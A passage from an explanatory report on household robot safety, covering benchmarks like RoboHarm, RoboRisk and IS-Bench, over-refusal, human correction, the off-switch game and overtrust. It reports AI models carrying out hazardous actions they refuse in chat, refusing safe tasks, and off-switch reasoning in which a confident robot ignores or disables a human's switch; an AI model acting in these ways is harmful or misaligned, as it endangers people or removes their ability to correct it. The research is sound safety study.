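*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a real robot. Its test, RoboHarm, has only five requests, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The paper measured how often models refused for safety reasons. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they controlled a simulated arm by commanding the position of its hand. On the real arm, six of them refused in 18% of 612 trials. The highest rate there was 41%, from three models that commanded the arm's joints directly.

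Missing information doesn't explain the drop in refusals. When models planned as a robot in text, with a list of the objects, they refused the compressed-air can in 51 of 70 samples. With the same list and control of the simulated arm, they never refused it. On the real robot, models went ahead with the can in 174 runs and didn't mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on both cleaning products in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to mix them in 18.

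One RoboHarm request is more obviously violent and would lead the robot to stab a baby doll. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports that four of six models refused it in most trials. RoboHarm has only one wording for each request, so the exact refusal rates may not hold for other wordings.

Vision-language-action models can't refuse in words, and the eight tested in LBJ-Bench caused relatively little harm because they could rarely do the tasks. Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless examples of similar tasks. It then completed 39% of the harmless scenes, up from 19%. But because the training didn't teach it when to stop, it also caused harm in 35% of the hazardous scenes, up from 19%.

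### Hazards that appear during a task

Some dangers arise only as the robot carries out a request. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of a robot that is asked to "cook some food" and leaves a fire hazard behind. Checking the kitchen afterwards could catch a stove left on, but it would miss that the robot had put an apple on a dirty plate if the robot later wiped the plate.

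*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks safety throughout a task. Its 161 simulated household tasks contain 388 risks, each with a condition that the robot must meet before or after a particular step. For instance, the robot should move a bottle of oil away from the burner before lighting it, and turn the burner off after cooking. A task counts as safely completed only if the robot finishes it and meets every condition that applies.

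Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best result, finished 79% of the tasks but only 42.5% safely, even though the prompt told it to consider potential hazards. When the prompt made it list the risks first, it finished 52.5% safely. With the first prompt, it met 90% of the safety conditions that followed a risky step but only 30% of those that came before one. Lu and colleagues think this is because a model can work out from its own list of actions that the stove is still on, but has to notice the oil bottle in the picture.

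Newer models would probably score higher, although GPT-6-Astra made similar mistakes in the simulated apartment described earlier.

SafeAgentBench is an older test in which agents carry out household instructions in simulation. Its hazardous instructions state the harm, so the agent doesn't have to find it in the scene. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes using 269 hazardous and 269 harmless tasks from it. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) scores both what the agent does and the meaning of its plan. Even the best agents of the time struggled to reject hazardous tasks, and a better language model improved their planning but did little for their safety awareness. That no longer seems to hold in general. In LBJ-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon refused far more often than GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and faster model, although xAI's flagship, Grok 4.7, refused only 25% of the time.

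*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of danger with RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some requests are dangerous from the start, and some need a safer route. In others, a hazard appears partway through, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. A fourth group depends on something the robot learned earlier, and a fifth tests resistance to planted instructions. People judge each run as harmful, as safe and successful, or as safe but incomplete.

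Without extra safeguards, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest harm rate in simulation, at 9%, and GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate of safe success, at 79%. Astra's harm rate was 11%, much lower than its 39% in LBJ-Bench, perhaps partly because many RoboRisk tasks have a safe solution. The models also ran at a high reasoning setting in RoboRisk and a low one in LBJ-Bench.

Some failures created hazards, and others came from forgetting a person's needs. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Claude Opus 5.5 served a pear to someone who had just mentioned a pear allergy, and Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup for someone who could take only one. The researchers saw no other cases of forgetting except in two weaker models.

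Zhu and colleagues then added a safeguard called LEASH, in which a second, faster model looks at the camera images and checks the request, each action, and steps that may be irreversible, such as pouring or letting go. With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11% to zero, and its safe success rate rose slightly, to 81%. The checks added less than 2% to the average running time for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

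On the real arm, four models with the safeguard caused no harm in 13 runs each. Thirteen runs are too few to establish that a robot is safe, since a robot that causes harm in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13.

### Misjudging what different people need

An action that is harmless to one person can be dangerous to another. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues studied how language models choose a robot's actions towards different people.

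Researchers gave models sentences to complete, such as one in which a household cleaning robot must decide whether its owner wants the home "very clean", "moderately clean" or "acceptable". They changed the description of the owner's age, disability, religion or nationality, and compared the probabilities of the answers. Other sentences concerned how close to stand to someone, how far to trust them, or how urgently to rescue them. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people.

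A label like this changes what the robot expects a person to want, so the robot may offer the wrong help or none. Azeem and colleagues point out that some blind people organise their belongings very carefully, so moving those belongings unexpectedly can be disruptive. A robot that assumed a blind owner cared little about tidiness could put things where the owner can't find them.

The researchers also tested open-ended requests, and every model failed. Models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids, among other things. Such a request can sound innocent. Someone who wants the bedroom floor clear for cleaning might ask the robot to put everything in the hall, including a walking frame beside the bed. The frame isn't hot, sharp or poisonous, so a robot that checks only for dangerous objects has no reason to leave it. But the person who uses it may need it to reach the bathroom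 at night and could fall without it. To recognise the hazard, the robot has to know what the person needs the frame for.

The study tested older models that answered in text, so it can't show how often a current robot would take the frame. But it identifies a kind of harm that the tabletop tests largely miss, because the hazards in those tests mostly come from objects that would endanger almost anyone.

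### When refusing or freezing does the harm

A robot that refuses every request will never pour bleach into ammonia, but it will also leave someone who can't get out of bed without water. Refusing does more harm when the person has no other way to get what they need.

RoboRisk contains a clear example of too much caution. The Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, caused no harm in 39 runs on an adapted set of simulated tasks, but it succeeded safely in only 28% of them. All of those successes came from the two kinds of task in which refusing or stopping was the right response. In one run, after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy, the robot wouldn't carry out a safe instruction to put down a plate.

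The stronger models had trouble near people. With the safeguard on, the same four models each failed to complete two of the 13 tasks on the real arm: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Someone who cooks sitting down may need that second kind of help. Some models lifted the arm and then declined, while others moved the knife far from the hand and never finished the handover. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Human-Presence Gap".

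LBJ-Bench gives an upper limit on needless refusals. Gemini 4 Argon completed 92% of the harmless episodes, so it refused at most 8% of them. The limit is 14% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for Claude Fable 5.2. The true rates are probably lower, because clumsiness will have caused some of the failures.

Even an 8% rate of needless refusals could matter in a home, where most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous, and a robot refuses 72% of those and 8% of the others. It will stop about 7 dangerous actions and refuse about 80 harmless requests. Suppose also that each dangerous action does 3,000 units of harm, in the invented units used earlier, and each needless refusal does 30. The refusals then prevent 21,000 units of harm and cause 2,400. But for someone who can't do the job themselves, each needless refusal might do 300 units of harm. The refusals would then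 cause 24,000 units, more than they prevent, and this person would be better off with a robot that never refused.

Safety prompts can also keep robots from finishing tasks. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o list the risks first, the share of tasks it finished fell from 81% to 54%, but the share it finished safely stayed at 34%. The prompt replaced many unsafe completions with unfinished tasks. That is an improvement if finishing the task would have started a fire, but not if the only hazard was an unwiped plate and someone goes without dinner.

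Newer tests have begun to cover alternatives to refusing. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which extends the series from recognising danger to supervising a robot's actions. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Google also reports that its new model stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Stopping near people suits a robot stacking shelves, but a care robot has to come close to the person it is helping.

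None of the tests in which robots act covers a case like the man on the edge of his bed. LBJ-Bench, RoboHarm and RoboRisk use tabletop arms, and IS-Bench doesn't simulate what people do in the room, so these tests can't show how often a robot would lift someone who wanted only a steadying hand, or fail to offer that hand. If the robot isn't sure whether the man wants to be lifted or steadied, it can hold out its arm and let him decide how much weight to put on it.

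## Stopping, correcting and undoing a mistaken robot

Suppose the man on the edge of his bed feels the robot start to lift him when he only wanted an arm to hold. To limit the harm, he has to notice the mistake in time, which is easier if he can tell what the robot is about to do. He also needs to be able to intervene from where he is sitting. Finally, the robot has to learn the right lesson from his intervention, or it may lift him again tomorrow.

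### Seeing the mistake coming

A robot can show where it is going by how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which is what someone who already knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets someone who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. The two can conflict. If two cups stand close together, the shortest reach for the left one looks much like a reach for the right one. An arm that first swings out to the left takes a longer path but makes its goal clear sooner.

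*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a common measure:

legibility = ∫ P(g* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability an observer would assign to the robot's true goal, g*, after watching until time t, and f(t) gives early moments more weight. Suppose an observer judges the goal at three moments, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If the straight reach makes them 50%, 60% and then 90% sure of the left cup, its legibility is 0.60. If the curved reach makes them 80%, 90% and then 95% sure, its legibility is 0.86.

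Exaggerating a robot's motion helps people infer its goal only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), people became less confident about the goal when the robot's path strayed too far from what they expected.

What people need to know also depends on where they are. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports a study in which 45 people walked along a hallway while a robot came the other way. People moved more smoothly, and found the robot less demanding, when its motion showed which side it would pass on rather than where it was going. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion, which makes a robot's intent clear, still helped people move smoothly when they were distracted. Someone in the kitchen doorway needs to know which side the robot will pass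 on, while the person who wants dinner on the sofa needs to know which table it is heading for.

Legible motion may not lead people to correct a robot sooner, though. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes. Participants could grab the arm and guide it elsewhere. The study found no evidence that legible motion made corrections earlier or more accurate, although with 10 people per condition it could have missed a modest effect.

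When people did correct an error, they tended to step in late. If the arm moved legibly or took the efficient path, only 4% to 16% of its path remained on average when they did, depending mainly on how often the robot was right. On a five-metre trip across a living room, that would be 20 to 80 cm. The manual for one mobile robot, Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, advises allowing up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, so a robot like that would reach the wrong table before it stopped.

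A robot can give people more time to object by announcing what it is about to do. If it says "I'm taking the plates to the dining table" before it sets off, the person can object at any point before it arrives, even if their back is turned. But if the robot announces every movement, its owner will soon stop listening.

### What a push can teach

Many robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way while the person pushes, then returns to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

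Their robot scores each possible path on features such as how close a cup stays to the table, and gives each feature a weight, θ. When someone pushes the arm, the program estimates the path the person would prefer and updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path))

Φ is a path's score on each feature, and α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot then replans the rest of the task, so the correction lasts after the person lets go.

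Suppose the person pushes the arm down because it is carrying a cup too high. The push raises the score for closeness to the table from 0.2 to 0.6, but it also tilts the cup, which lowers the score for uprightness from 0.9 to 0.7. With α at 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, so the robot learns to carry the cup lower. But the weight on uprightness falls by 0.1, so the robot also gives less priority to avoiding spills. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues developed a second version that updates only the weight of the feature whose score changed most.

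In the first experiment, 10 people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. An arm that learned from the corrections needed less force and less time from people than one that only gave way when pushed, and it followed the desired path more closely. People's rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't find the learning arm more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

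A second study, with 12 people, compared the two update rules. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it gave a more accurate weight for the angle but a less accurate one for the height.

Neither rule can learn about a feature that isn't on the robot's list, which is the problem Bobu and colleagues tried to detect with β. Even with a complete list, the robot may not be able to tell what a push was meant to correct. For example, someone who drags the robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and lengthens its path.

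In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest moving an object in the scene, such as a laptop, instead of correcting the robot's arm. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the moved object can explain why it became acceptable. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the four models learned from arm corrections that the laptop was what mattered, but one learned it from changes to the scene. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it isn't yet clear whether ordinary users would find this method natural.

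The timing of a correction is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to the person until they step in, and that the corrected path is better than the one it replaces. They tested these assumptions on 876 corrections from a study of 120 people. The first was best for forecasting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, and the second was especially useful for inferring the goal. A model that used both did well at both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in its training data. A robot with such a forecast could slow down before anyone had to grab it, but Wang and Fitzgerald tested the method only on recordings.

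The first assumption may not hold for a clumsy robot. In the 2025 study, people waited longer before correcting a robot that was usually wrong, perhaps to give it the benefit of the doubt, so their silence was poor evidence that they were happy with what it was doing.

### Spoken corrections

People can correct a robot by speech from across the room, even if they aren't strong enough to push it. They can also name the right goal, as in "No, the coffee table".

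In *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022) turned sentences into new intermediate goals or constraints for a robot's planner. On tasks where the planner had failed, one correction raised success to 81% and two raised it to 93%. *No, to the Right* (2023) let people speak corrections such as "Tilt down a little bit!" at any point during a movement.

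*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) used spoken corrections both to redirect a robot and to train it. One program chose each step and described it in words, and another carried it out. A spoken correction temporarily replaced the first program's choice. Training that program on the corrections then raised performance from 15% to 45%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that more recent work also uses spoken feedback to update a robot's safety limits while it is moving.

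A robot learns much less from a bare "no". If it is carrying the plates to the dining table and its list of possible destinations contains only that and the coffee table, it will conclude that the person wants the plates on the coffee table. But the plates may be for the neighbour, or the person may want the robot to wait until a toddler has moved.

### What a robot gains by letting people stop it

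A hard-wired stop button works whatever the robot has calculated, but a push or a spoken "wait" works only if the robot's program responds to it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot whose goal is to do what a person wants, but which is uncertain what that is, would do better by letting the person stop it.

In their game, the robot has three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Acting is worth U to the person, who knows whether U is positive or negative, while the robot has only a belief about it. Switching off is worth zero. The robot's incentive to wait is

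Δ = (expected value of waiting) − (the better of acting at once and switching off)

In the example of the two plates, a right guess is worth 30 and a wrong one −60, as in the earlier table. If the robot is two-thirds sure that the dining table is right, acting at once is worth 0 on average. If it first waits for a decision from a person who never errs, only the right deliveries go ahead, so waiting is worth ⅔ × 30 = 20 on average. The next table also includes people who make the wrong decision 10% or 30% of the time.

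| Robot's belief in the dining table | Value of acting at once | Δ, person never errs | Δ, person errs 10% of the time | Δ, person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 90% | 21 | 6 | 2.7 | −3.9 |
| 99% | 29.1 | 0.6 | −2.4 | −8.5 |

A robot never loses by waiting for a person who never errs, but it gains less from waiting as it grows more certain. If the person is unreliable, a confident robot does better on average by ignoring them. In the original paper's model, people err mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

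This reasoning depends on how accurate the robot's belief is. A robot that reports 99% confidence but is right 67% of the time would calculate that it should ignore a person who errs 10% of the time, even though waiting would gain 16. Making the robot doubt everything doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the robot less useful. The game also assumes that waiting has no downside and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the person wanted in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first and decide afterwards.

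### When no move by the person can redirect the robot

A robot can take account of everything a person does and still be impossible to redirect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building task. ("Corrigible" means that people can correct the robot.) The person and the robot will each add one block to a stack of two. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

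The robot first assumes that the person chooses blocks as if working alone. Someone who wants A must put their block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore doubles the odds of A. If the robot initially gave A a 20% probability, this rises only to 33%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes sure of B and adds the side block. The person gets B either way, as they do whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third.

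Lazarski and Fisac instead propose a robot that expects people to choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wants B should put their block on top, which is as useful as putting it at the side and makes clear that they want B. The robot can therefore take a block at the side to mean that the person wants A, whatever it believed before.

They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result, as good as if the robot had known the goal all along, in tasks that meet two conditions. Every goal must have moves that indicate only that goal, and the person must lose nothing by making them. The proof assumes near-perfect reasoning by both sides. They checked the result by calculation on the block task, without human participants.

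Real people may not think about what the robot will infer from their moves. Suppose people want A 20% of the time and place their blocks as if they were alone. The first robot always builds B, so it is wrong 20% of the time. The second builds A whenever the first block goes at the side. People who want B put it there half the time, so this robot is wrong 40% of the time. The argument for the second robot is that people can learn to direct it, whereas no move changes what the first one builds. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern about wrong assumptions but argue that the greater control is worth having.

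### Why stopping can be dangerous

Cutting the power is safe for most factory robots, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid balancing on two legs falls over if its power is cut. Locking its joints doesn't help, because the robot then topples like an upright pendulum, according to the *AI-SafeHumanRobot* project page from RPTU, a German university. The robot has to keep balancing to stand still, and there is no certified way yet to guarantee that it will. The standards body ISO is still drafting requirements for such robots in industry.

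*Physical AI* (2026) describes three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts power, and category 2 keeps the power on after stopping. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents a further hazard. Cutting power can make a robot release what it is holding, such as a pan of hot oil or a person it is lifting out of bed.

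Researchers are training humanoids to stop without falling. The system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) estimates whether the robot can still come to a stable stand, and switches to a controlled fall if it can't. It stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 simulated starting positions and failed from about 6,500. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports running a similar monitor on a real humanoid. A controlled fall may be the best choice on an open floor, but beside a bed it could seriously injure the person lying there.

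### Stopping, reaching a safe state and undoing

Stopping a robot prevents further movement. Reaching a safe state means removing the immediate danger, and this may require the robot to move more. Undoing a mistake means trying to restore what the robot changed.

| Mistake | Stop | Reach a safe state | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying plates to the wrong table | Prevents the delivery, but may block the way | Put the plates down and move aside | Return them to the counter |
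| Lifting a man who wanted only support | Leaves him half lifted | Lower him gently | Can't take away pain or fright |
| Moving a hot pan that should have stayed on the stove | Leaves the pan in mid-air | Set it on a heatproof surface | Put it back, though dinner may be late |
| Cracking the first of two eggs saved for a cake | Saves the second egg | No immediate danger to remove | Impossible, but someone can buy another egg |

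A person who takes over from the robot may need several seconds to understand the situation. *Physical AI* points out that if the robot can't safely wait that long, it needs a way to make the wait safe without help.

To undo a mistake, the robot also has to guess again what the person wants. Someone who shouts "stop" at the robot with the plates may want them back on the counter, by the sofa, or on the dining table once the toddler has moved. The robot can put the plates down somewhere safe straight away, but it should ask before carrying them anywhere else.

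## Why people trust helping robots too much

People can limit a robot's mistake with a push, a shout or a stop button only if they notice the mistake and decide to act. In experiments, people have followed robots that had gone wrong in front of them minutes earlier, and checked a robot less and less often after it had worked well for a few weeks.

Researchers call this overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its reliability warrants. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, quote a definition under which overtrust can arise when a person underestimates either how likely the robot is to make a mistake or how much they stand to lose if it does.

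### How relaxed checking can cancel out a better robot

When a person is the last safeguard, the harm depends on both the robot and the person:

harm rate = chance that the robot errs × chance that nobody catches the error

Suppose a robot gets 5% of its tasks wrong and its owner catches 80% of the errors in time. The rest do harm, which amounts to 1% of all tasks (5% × 20%). The manufacturer then halves the error rate to 2.5%. The owner sees fewer mistakes, pays less attention and now catches only 20% of them. Harm rises to 2% of tasks (2.5% × 80%), twice the original rate, even though the robot makes half as many errors. The table gives these invented figures per 1,000 tasks, with two cases in between.

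| Robot and owner | Errors | Caught | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot, owner catches 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Better robot, owner catches 80% | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Better robot, owner catches 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Better robot, owner catches 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The better robot reduces harm only if its owner still catches more than 60% of its errors. That share can fall below 60% even if the owner is as attentive as before, because the manufacturer may have fixed the obvious errors first. For example, the robot may no longer take plates to the wrong table but still file letters in the wrong drawer, which is harder to spot.

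People can check a robot less without overtrusting it, though. In the units used earlier, an object in the wrong room is a loss of 60. Suppose that checking is a loss of 3 and always catches the error. With a 5% error rate, a check prevents an average loss of 3, which just makes up for the loss from checking. At 2.5%, it prevents only 1.5, so the owner is right to stop. But if the robot is throwing away papers and a mistake would be a loss of 3,000, a check at the same 2.5% error rate prevents an average loss of 75. The owner can sensibly stop checking where the robot puts the plates, but would be overtrusting it if they stopped checking the papers too.

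### Following a robot that has just failed

In the best-known experiment, Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher was steering the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

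The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly. Thirteen people is a small group, but the result suggests that this reaction wasn't rare. If only half of all people would follow such a robot, the chance that all 13 would do so is about one in 8,000.

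The researchers tried other failures in smaller tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people didn't leave the way they had come in.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied the question in a home. Each of 40 participants arrived at a house to have lunch with a friend, who was late, and a robot received them instead. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for the others it responded wrongly to a choice they had entered and sometimes drove the wrong way. The robot then made four odd requests: to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

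People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked. Of the 40 participants, 27 poured the juice into the plant. But their willingness depended on the kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone, so they gave some thought to the harm.

In 2017, Serena Booth and colleagues published an experiment on people who didn't know they were being studied. A robot outside a locked student residence asked passers-by to let it in. There were 72 trials, according to the robotics news site Robohub. Individuals let the robot in 76% of the time when it seemed to be delivering cookies, and groups let it in about 70% of the time. One person ran away and called security. Fifteen people thought the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway.

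### Why people go along

Robinette and colleagues suspect that the guide robot became an authority figure once people were under time pressure. Its label and lights suggested that it was built for this emergency. Wagner, one of the researchers, told the institute that people seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do".

Politeness may also have led people to follow the guide robot. The researchers considered this possibility, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* Refusing a robot also takes some effort, since the person has to interrupt it, work out an alternative and perhaps explain themselves. When Salem's team asked participants about their decisions, 26 of the 40 gave answers that the researchers classed as "autopilot", such as saying they found a request odd but followed it without question.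 Only six expressed regret, according to *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015).

People also relax over time. To test the effect of good past performance, Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they could take a jungle trip, shown as pictures and interesting facts, or check on the cat from a village, which meant sitting through a dull video of the drive there. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row.

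Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 on a 0-to-10 scale over the first three weeks, while checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. In the end, 58% of the imaginary cats died. Three good weeks were weak evidence of safety, because a robot that fails one day in eight would still have about a 6% chance of going three weeks without failing.

The doubling in the multiplication example would need a much steeper fall in attention than this study found. The share of days without a check rose from 54% to 67%. If only a check on the same day could catch a failure, people would have missed about a quarter more failures than before, and a robot with half as many failures would still have done less harm overall. But the study covered only four imagined weeks, and attention might fall further over the years a household robot could run.

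Ullrich and colleagues also suggest that people too readily assume a robot that succeeds at one task will succeed at another. That would explain why an owner who has seen the robot handle the plates well trusts it with the papers too.

### Trust in the robot or in the people behind it

People may follow a robot without trusting it. Robinette's team acknowledged that its volunteers might have known they were in no real danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. They might also have trusted the university not to lead them anywhere unsafe. In Salem's home study, eight of the 40 participants said that they had complied because it was an experiment or that they wouldn't normally act that way, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

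Better staging can only partly solve this. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns against assuming that people would react in a real emergency as they do in the laboratory. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, therefore built virtual emergencies, including a spreading fire. These were meant to provoke more genuine reactions without endangering anyone, but participants still know they are wearing a headset for a study.

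The passers-by at the student residence had no experimenter to please, so their behaviour is better evidence on this point. It isn't clear that they trusted the robot either. They may have trusted the building's security, or thought a small robot with cookies could do little harm. The 13 who suspected a bomb and still opened the door can hardly have trusted the robot.

Someone who suspects a robot and lets it carry on prevents no harm, whatever their reasons. But those reasons help predict what people will do at home, where there is no researcher to obey. People there may still trust a robot because they trust the manufacturer, the hospital or the daughter who installed it. One of Salem's participants explained that "you trust the robot has been programmed appropriately".

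### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

A robot that keeps a household's schedule can disagree with its owner about something the owner can't easily check. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot telling its user that it was 4 pm and time for their medicine. The user remembered the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered one, and ten gave a different answer.

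The choice depended heavily on what people thought had caused the disagreement. The table covers the four most common explanations.

| Likeliest cause, according to the participant | People | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| A fault or wrong information in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else changed the schedule | 35 | 34% |

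Wang and colleagues think these answers show a tendency towards overtrust. But they don't say which time was right, and a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory, so many of the 113 may have chosen sensibly. The stronger evidence comes from the 16 people who blamed the robot and would still have taken the medicine when it told them to. Even these participants were deciding for a fictional person in a video.

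In half of the videos, the robot explained that the schedule had been changed through a family account on an iPad. The share of people who thought that somebody else had changed it rose from 5% to 35%, and the share who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%. Of those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot when it gave this explanation and 73% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation helped people see how the robot could be wrong, but it didn't clearly make them less likely to obey it.

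### When people give up on a robot

Other experiments found the opposite reaction. In the evacuation researchers' earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that a single mistake can cause a large loss of trust. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* used an interactive storyboard about a home robot and found that bigger errors went with a greater loss of trust.

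The studies disagree partly because of what they measured. Salem's participants gave the faulty robot lower ratings and then obeyed it. After the feeding robot failed, trust in it fell from 7.8 to 3.4, well below its starting level, but the average number of checks that week rose only from 2.3 to 2.6. The failures came partway through the week, which left people little time to react. Still, a low trust rating is poor evidence that someone will step in next time. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real urgency may also make people more compliant, because following the robot lets them share responsibility for what happens.

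Giving up on a robot also does harm. Salem's team gives the example of a patient who ignores a correct reminder to take their medicine because they doubt the robot's competence. For household tasks, the units used earlier give a rough idea of the loss. If a robot is right 97.5% of the time, and its owner gains 30 units from a right action and loses 60 from a wrong one, the owner gains about 28 units per task on average, even if nobody checks the robot's work. An owner who abandons it over one misplaced bowl loses that benefit. If a wrong action instead loses the owner 3,000 units, the same robot leaves them about 46 units worse off per task, and they should stop using it without checking its work.

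Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether a robot could regain people's trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving them more reasons to trust it, and found that timing was crucial. Regaining trust is only a benefit if the robot has become reliable enough to deserve it. If an apology restores trust but the fault remains, the robot makes errors just as often and people are less likely to catch them.

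### What warnings and stated uncertainty achieve

General warnings wear off quickly. Before the imagined safari, Ullrich and colleagues showed some participants a video of the feeding robot botching a meal, and others a video of it succeeding. Initial trust was 3.5 after the bad video and 6.5 after the good one. After one week of successful feeding, trust had risen to 6.8 and 7.6, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked or how many cats died. Negative customer reviews didn't make people check significantly more either.

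Explanations can make people rely on a robot more without helping them judge whether it is right. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one.

In the staged fire, the researchers found that only an error during the emergency itself stopped people from following the robot, and even then some carried on. This suggests that a warning should be about the action in progress. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such warnings with recordings of an on-screen puzzle. In each recording, a person described a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, chose one from a set of lookalikes. The person couldn't see which piece it had placed, and the AI's reply often just repeated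 their vague description.

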